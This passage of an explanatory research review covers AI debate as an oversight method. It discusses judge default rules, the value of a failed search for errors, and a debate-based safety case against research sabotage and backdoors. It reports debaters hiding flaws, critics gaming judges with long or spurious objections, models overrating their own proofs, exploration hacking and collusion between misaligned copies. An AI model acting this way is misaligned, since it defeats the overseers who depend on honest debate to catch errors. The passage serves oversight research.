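They used the difference to replace human labelling in their last two rounds of training. Several copies of the critic examined each new proof. When an analysis alleged an error, the meta-verifier reviewed that analysis several times. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were upheld by a majority of their reviews, the proof received that score. If no alleged error survived review, the proof counted as correct, which treats a failed search for errors as evidence that the proof has none.

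The experiment also supports using an opponent instead of asking a model to criticise itself. When the proof-writing model had to write and assess a proof in one answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues reduced this problem by rewarding the model for honest assessments of its own work. Human experts gave the final model 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, after repeated rounds of criticism and revision.

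Li and colleagues call this training "debate-like", but the meta-verifier does not compete with the critic. It is rewarded for agreeing with experts and gains nothing when the critic fails, so unlike a debater defending a proof, it has no incentive to dismiss a sound criticism.

### Arguments that no machine can check

In the experiments with code and Lean, software rejects false refutations automatically, so the results mainly measure how well models find real errors. Written proofs are closer to open-ended questions because a person has to decide whether an alleged error is real. Even there, expert graders missed serious errors, and models often rejected a bad proof for the wrong reason. Both problems are unlikely to be smaller in a dispute about economic policy, where experts may disagree about whether something is a flaw.

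Sinha and colleagues left counterexamples to claims in ordinary language for future work. No one seems to have published measurements of both rates for policy advice, historical explanations or similar arguments. OpenAI's study of summaries comes closest, but a reader can settle many disputes about a summary by checking the original text, and a policy argument has no original to check.

Most of the errors in these experiments were also accidental, since contestants usually wanted their programs to work and the models were trying to write valid proofs. A dishonest debater can choose the flaw that is hardest to find, and the theoretical limits on blind search then apply. REFUTE's planted bugs were a small natural example of deliberate concealment, but the researchers removed them because they would have distorted the benchmark.

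The false-alarm rates apply least well to debate. Claude Opus 4.8 objected to fewer than 4% of valid proofs when it had nothing to gain by objecting. A dishonest debater facing a true claim has to object every time, so what matters is how often the judge accepts the objection. Elasky and colleagues' experiments suggest that judges could accept it often, since some AI judges checked less once a critic had spoken. A direct test would use arguments that experts had examined closely, with errors planted in half of them. It would reward critics for persuading a judge that every argument was flawed. Researchers could then count the planted errors that the critics found and the invented ones that the judge believed.

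## What the judge does when neither side is refuted

Alice claims that a program sorts every list correctly, and Bob claims that it fails on at least one. The debate ends without Bob naming a failing list or Alice proving that none exists. The judge still has to give a verdict, because training the debaters requires a reward, and that verdict depends on the default rule.

### Four default rules

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues had the judge assume by default that an argument is correct if the other debater can't show a flaw in it. Alice then wins whenever her program works, provided that the judge never accepts a false counterexample. She also wins whenever the program has a bug that Bob doesn't find. A dishonest debater can therefore aim for an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can locate. Barnes and colleagues named this as the next problem they had to solve.

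This default is also incomplete. Nobody has refuted Alice's "every list" or Bob's "some list", and they can't both be right. The burden of production breaks the tie, since Bob has to name the list he says exists. This burden doesn't help if the debaters offer long arguments for incompatible answers and neither can find a flaw in the other's. Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater might try to force a draw by delaying, confusing the judge or relying on a computation too long for anyone to check.

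An argument can also survive because nothing in it is false. Alice might say that the program has passed a million tests and that thousands of companies use it. Bob can't dispute either statement if both are true, but neither shows that the program handles repeated items. To fix this, *Debate update* adds a question to every round about which answer is better, given what the debaters have said in that round. Bob can then continue the debate on that question and explain why Alice's true statements don't support her conclusion.

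The opposite default requires the claimant to prove the claim, as drug regulators do. If the judge can check proofs reliably, no faulty program gets through. But Alice also loses whenever her program is correct and she can't prove it, and such proofs can be as laborious as the one for the repaired TimSort. The two defaults differ on universal claims such as Alice's, but they give the same result for an existential claim once the burden of production applies, because a failing list is also a proof that one exists.

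Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a debater should be able to win by admitting ignorance and showing that the ignorance is justified. A judge can also report a probability instead of choosing a side. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach, asking an AI judge for eight separate verdicts on each debate. If six of the eight favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

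The table applies the four defaults to the claim that a program sorts every list, assuming that the judge never accepts a false counterexample or a false proof.

| Default rule | Faulty programs it lets through | Correct programs it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| An unrefuted argument stands | Those with a bug that Bob can't find and show | None |
| The claimant must prove the claim | None | Those that Alice can't prove correct |
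| A justified plea of ignorance wins | None, but the answer is "unknown" if nobody finds the bug | None, but the answer is "unknown" if nobody finds a proof |
| The judge reports a probability | None outright, but they score too high if the judge overrates Bob's search | None outright, but they score too low if the judge underrates Bob's search |

### When "I don't know" should win

Irving and colleagues expected some questions to be too hard for debate, either because the debaters don't know the answer or because the debate would take too long. If the debaters had to answer anyway, the judge couldn't tell when they were guessing. But a judge who accepted every "I don't know" would learn nothing, so a debater who says it has to defend that answer.

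One of their examples is a debate about who wins a certain game if both players play perfectly. The debate has room for only 100 moves. Alice says the game will last longer than that, and they test her claim by playing, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that 100 moves are enough. If he doesn't, Alice has shown that the answer depends on longer lines of play.

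Long lines of play don't always justify a plea of ignorance. In another example, Alice wants a high final score, Bob wants a low one, and the question is whether Bob can hold the score to 4 or less. Some lines take three moves, but the debate allows only two. In one version of the game, Bob can steer to an ending worth 4 or 2 within two moves, so the longer lines make no difference and Alice can't justify pleading ignorance. In the other version, Alice can head for a three-move line that Bob can avoid only by accepting an ending worth 10. The score with best play is 5, so the correct answer is no. Alice can't establish that in two moves, but she can show that the question is still open.

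Go has many long lines of play that don't matter. Professional games rarely last more than 400 moves, although mathematicians have constructed artificial games of more than $10^{47}$ moves.

In the sorting debate, a debater who pleads ignorance is making a universal claim, that nothing either debater could show within the rules would settle the question. A list the program fails to sort would refute this claim, as would a proof that the program is correct. If the opponent finds neither, the debater who pleaded ignorance wins, even though one of them may exist, so a weak opponent makes too many questions look unanswerable.

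Irving and colleagues say the judge has to strike a balance. Debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can be certain of anything. Developers would notice that failure, because the debaters would keep pleading ignorance. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which Alice answers confidently when she should have admitted ignorance, and Bob can't win by pointing this out.

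### How much a failed search is worth

Let $p$ be the probability, before the debate, that the program sorts every list. Let $r$ be the chance that Bob would show the judge a failing list if there were one. If the program is correct, he never shows one. If it is faulty, he fails to show one with probability $1-r$. So when no failing list has appeared, the probability that the program is correct is

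$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-r)}.$$

The search for Watkins's mermaid was a case of this formula with $p=0.5$ and $r=0.1$. The table gives the result for other values:

| Probability before the debate | After a weak search ($r=0.1$) | After a moderate search ($r=0.5$) | After a strong search ($r=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 91% | 95% | 99% |

A failed search multiplies the odds that the program is correct by $1/(1-r)$. A search with $r=0.9$ multiplies them by 10. Together, two independent searches with $r=0.5$ each multiply them by 4, which raises a 50% probability that the program is correct to 80%. But if two copies of the same model always miss the same bugs, the second search adds no evidence.

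Bob's skill at finding bugs is only part of $r$. He also has to show the failing list within the rules, and the judge has to check and accept it. If each of these three steps succeeds 80% of the time, $r$ is about 0.51. The value of $r$ also depends on where the bugs come from. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 broke about 65% of the wrong programs. A failed search of that quality would raise the judge's probability that a program is correct from 50% to 74%, though probably by less if somebody might have hidden a bug on purpose.

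A judge may not know $r$. *Debate update* considers an honest debater who has made a long, correct argument and wants the judge to draw confidence from the opponent's failure to find a flaw. The opponent might not have found a flaw if there were one, or the honest debater may not know whether the opponent would have found it. A third possibility is that the honest debater knows the opponent would have found it, but only from experience with many similar arguments, which the judge can't check. In this third case $r$ is high and the argument deserves to be believed, but the judge has no good reason to believe it.

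The formula assumes that the judge never accepts a false counterexample. Let $f$ be the chance that the judge accepts one when the program is correct, and let $r$ now be the chance that the judge accepts any counterexample, real or false, when the program is faulty. If the judge has accepted none, the probability that the program is correct becomes

$$\frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f)+(1-p)(1-r)}.$$

With $p=0.5$, $r=0.5$ and $f=0.2$, this is 62% instead of 67%. The effect is larger when a counterexample is accepted. That proved the program wrong when $f$ was zero, but now it leaves a 29% chance that the program is correct. If $f$ equals $r$, the judge learns nothing either way, and if $f$ is greater than $r$, the absence of an accepted counterexample is evidence *against* the program. That could happen if a debater finds it easier to invent a convincing flaw in a correct program than to find the real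 flaw in an incorrect one. A judge can keep $f$ close to zero by running the program on Bob's list, but has no such test for an argument about economic policy.

### Instructions for reading silence

Debates under Barnes and colleagues' rules could end when they reached the round limit or when no disputed objection was left. If a debate ended early, the judge had to interpret what the debaters hadn't said. The team instructed the judge to assume that any objection a debater had conceded would more likely than not have proved valid in a debate, and that no other claim had an obvious objection that the judge would probably have accepted.

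Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that these instructions were wrong, because debaters raise and concede objections to improve their chances of winning. Suppose Bob is dishonest and has a 10% chance of winning. He benefits from raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of success, so he raises one with a 20% chance. If his opponent, Alice, contests it, she has an 80% chance of winning, so she should concede it if that would leave her with an 85% chance. Under the instructions, the judge would then conclude that the objection is probably valid, even though it would have had only a 20% chance of persuading the judge if Alice had contested it.

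On the other hand, the judge can sometimes infer more from Bob's silence than the instructions allow for. If Bob had a 10% chance of winning, he would have raised any objection with better odds than that, so the judge can infer that he knew of none. But a debater with a 90% chance of winning has no reason to stake the debate on an objection with an 80% chance of success, so he may leave a good objection unsaid. The judge therefore needs to know who was ahead to interpret silence correctly, but who is ahead depends partly on how the judge will interpret silence. Barnes and colleagues recognised this circularity but didn't resolve it.

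They also argued that judges can assume one debater is completely honest even when neither is. If this assumption leads judges to prefer honest play to every kind of dishonest play, honesty is the best strategy, regardless of how judges treat two liars. How they treat two liars could still matter during training, when both debaters may be partly dishonest. If a judge reliably rewards only complete honesty, a very dishonest debater has no reason to become slightly more honest.

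### A price for continuing

The researchers tried choosing at random which debater would pick the next point to examine. A dishonest debater could then return to the same question each time it got to pick, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could settle. Later versions of the rules gave debaters a penalty to weigh before they continued.

*Debate update* describes a remedy called recursion payments. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If only one is willing, that debater chooses the next point. If both are, one of them gets the choice at random.

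If a win is worth 1 point and another round costs 0.02, the judge can infer from Bob's refusal to pay that he expected the round to raise his chance of winning by no more than two percentage points. This is good evidence for Alice's argument if Bob would recognise a flaw when he saw one. It is poor evidence if her argument has a thousand steps and Bob knows that one is false but not which. He would then have only a 0.1% chance of finding the false step by picking one at random, so he would still refuse to pay. The payments stop the debaters from endlessly repeating themselves, but the judge can't tell from Bob's refusal whether the argument is sound or has a flaw that is hard to find.

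### How judges have behaved

In most early experiments, judges had to choose between fixed answers to reading-comprehension questions. Kenton and colleagues summarise the results. The first debates between people, in 2022, had only one or two turns and did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found a benefit when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper by Kenton and others, had more mixed results when the debaters had no such advantage. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael then reported a gain from training the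 debaters.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of default rules, because it combines debates in which someone exposed an error with debates in which nobody did. If two thirds of debates contain a real refutation, a judge could be right in 95% of those, guess in the rest, and still be right 80% of the time overall.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' 2026 experiment gives better evidence about arguments that nobody opposes. They trained a model, Alice, to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model that could solve only about 66% of them as the judge. In the simplest version, Alice presented a solution, no critic examined it, and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. The judge's rewards to Alice kept rising during training, while her accuracy rose at first and then fell. The judge also got worse at telling her right answers from her wrong ones. Nobody had searched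 for errors, so $r$ was zero, and the judge should have given no weight to the lack of an objection.

In the debate version, a critic, Bob, attacked each solution before the judge decided. The judge kept telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. That peak was 74.7% on problems outside the training set, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two.

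Bob never stayed silent in these debates, because he earned whatever Alice lost and so had a reason to attack even correct solutions. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that he may lie, since developers would keep only Alice's solutions after training. The judge has to decide whether each objection is valid, and Alice needs a solution that can hold up against whatever Bob writes after reading it. In practice, this is close to putting the burden of proof on the claimant.

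Bob also found ways to win that had little to do with mathematics. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also have kept him from explaining subtle errors. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that even with the limits, his critiques combined specific mistakes with a lot of insistence that Alice was wrong. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, training made the solutions more accurate but also raised $f$, because the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

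The research group Arcadia Alignment found another way a judge can go wrong. Instead of training debaters, it imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and favouring the ones the judge preferred. On programming problems without a critic, this selection made solutions more likely to win but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic removed the effect, although selecting the most persuasive critiques brought no clear further gain.

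The critics in this experiment had no private space to reason, so they often announced several flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. By then, the researchers say, the judge would be very suspicious of the critic. The judge may then dismiss the real flaw and accept the argument, just as if the critic had found nothing. False alarms can therefore lower $r$ as well as raise $f$.

Speaking second gives Bob an advantage, because he can adapt his critique to Alice's solution while she has to prepare for any critique. Letting Alice reply can help. Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge was fooled sooner but that an extra round of debate could make up for this. In Arcadia Alignment's results, a reply increased accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. The judge's ability also matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky,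 Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved on one-sided advice when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

Human judges are also prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion instead of by whether it is valid. Irving and colleagues worried that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, nothing Bob says will change the judge's mind. A judge with good reasons for an opinion should start with a high $p$, but belief bias does further harm by making the judge dismiss real counterexamples and then treat the apparent lack of counterexamples as confirmation.

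Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, or giving more weight to people who are less prone to belief bias. The wording of instructions may also help, since people can score higher on science tests when asked what they know rather than what they believe. Findings are mixed in the studies Irving and colleagues cite on whether time pressure makes belief bias worse.

### "This code has no backdoor"

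A backdoor is a hidden part of a program that does something harmful when it receives a secret trigger. "This code has no backdoor" is a universal claim about every input the program might receive, so one working trigger would refute it. But the person or AI system that hid the backdoor chose the trigger. If the trigger is a 64-bit number, a billion random guesses have about one chance in 18 billion of including it. A critic who reads the code may do much better, unless the author has made the dangerous lines look harmless.

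Suppose the judge starts out thinking there is a 1% chance of a backdoor. Suppose also that the critic would find half of all backdoors. If the critic finds nothing, the judge should lower that estimate to about 0.5%. Whether a 0.5% risk is acceptable depends on what the backdoor could do, not on who won the debate.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example with false results or bugged code. It makes four main claims:

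1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a limit $\varepsilon$.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim is the hardest to make for a backdoor. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, and argue that sabotaging research effectively would still take a number of bad actions, $Z$. If a system performs 1,000 actions in a run, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, and $Z$ is 10, the chance of sabotage is about one in ten million. If one bad action is enough, as it may be with a backdoor, the chance is 63%. The sketch covers only settings where a few errors do little damage, and Buhl and colleagues don't expect the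 most dangerous future systems to work in such settings.

Buhl and colleagues have prover-estimator debate in mind, although their argument could use another protocol. Guan and Hou describe *When Debate Fails* as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate's incentives with trained language-model agents. According to Buhl and colleagues, the protocol returns no answer when small errors in the sub-claims could change the conclusion. This is a safe default, but the protocol is of little use if it often returns no answer. It would probably return none for "this code has no backdoor" if Alice split the claim into one sub-claim for each part of the program, because a single false sub-claim would make the whole claim false.

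The system's final research paper has to pass a stricter test. A version of the model trained as a checker debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims, and the company uses the paper only if it passes all $n$ debates. Each debate follows the 2019 default, so the paper passes if no flaw is exposed. Repeating the debates helps catch errors that critics find only some of the time, but not errors that every critic misses.

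A critic might also find the backdoor and not mention it. Buhl and colleagues call the general problem exploration hacking: debaters avoid certain winning moves during training, perhaps to keep people from learning about those moves, so training never reinforces them. Then $r$ could be close to zero no matter how skilled the critic is. The risk is greater when the critic and the author are copies of one model. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that two already misaligned systems could easily collude.

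The safety case therefore needs evidence that the debaters aren't holding back, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get it reliably. One idea is to keep training the critic while the author stays fixed. If the critic soon wins more often, the earlier debates had missed good objections, and the lack of a refutation in them was weaker evidence than it seemed.

In the meantime, a company can limit the damage that an undetected backdoor could do. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the research system works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It sends back a paper, and the company then resets the data centre. Someone still has to check the output, because any code that leaves the data centre could contain a backdoor.
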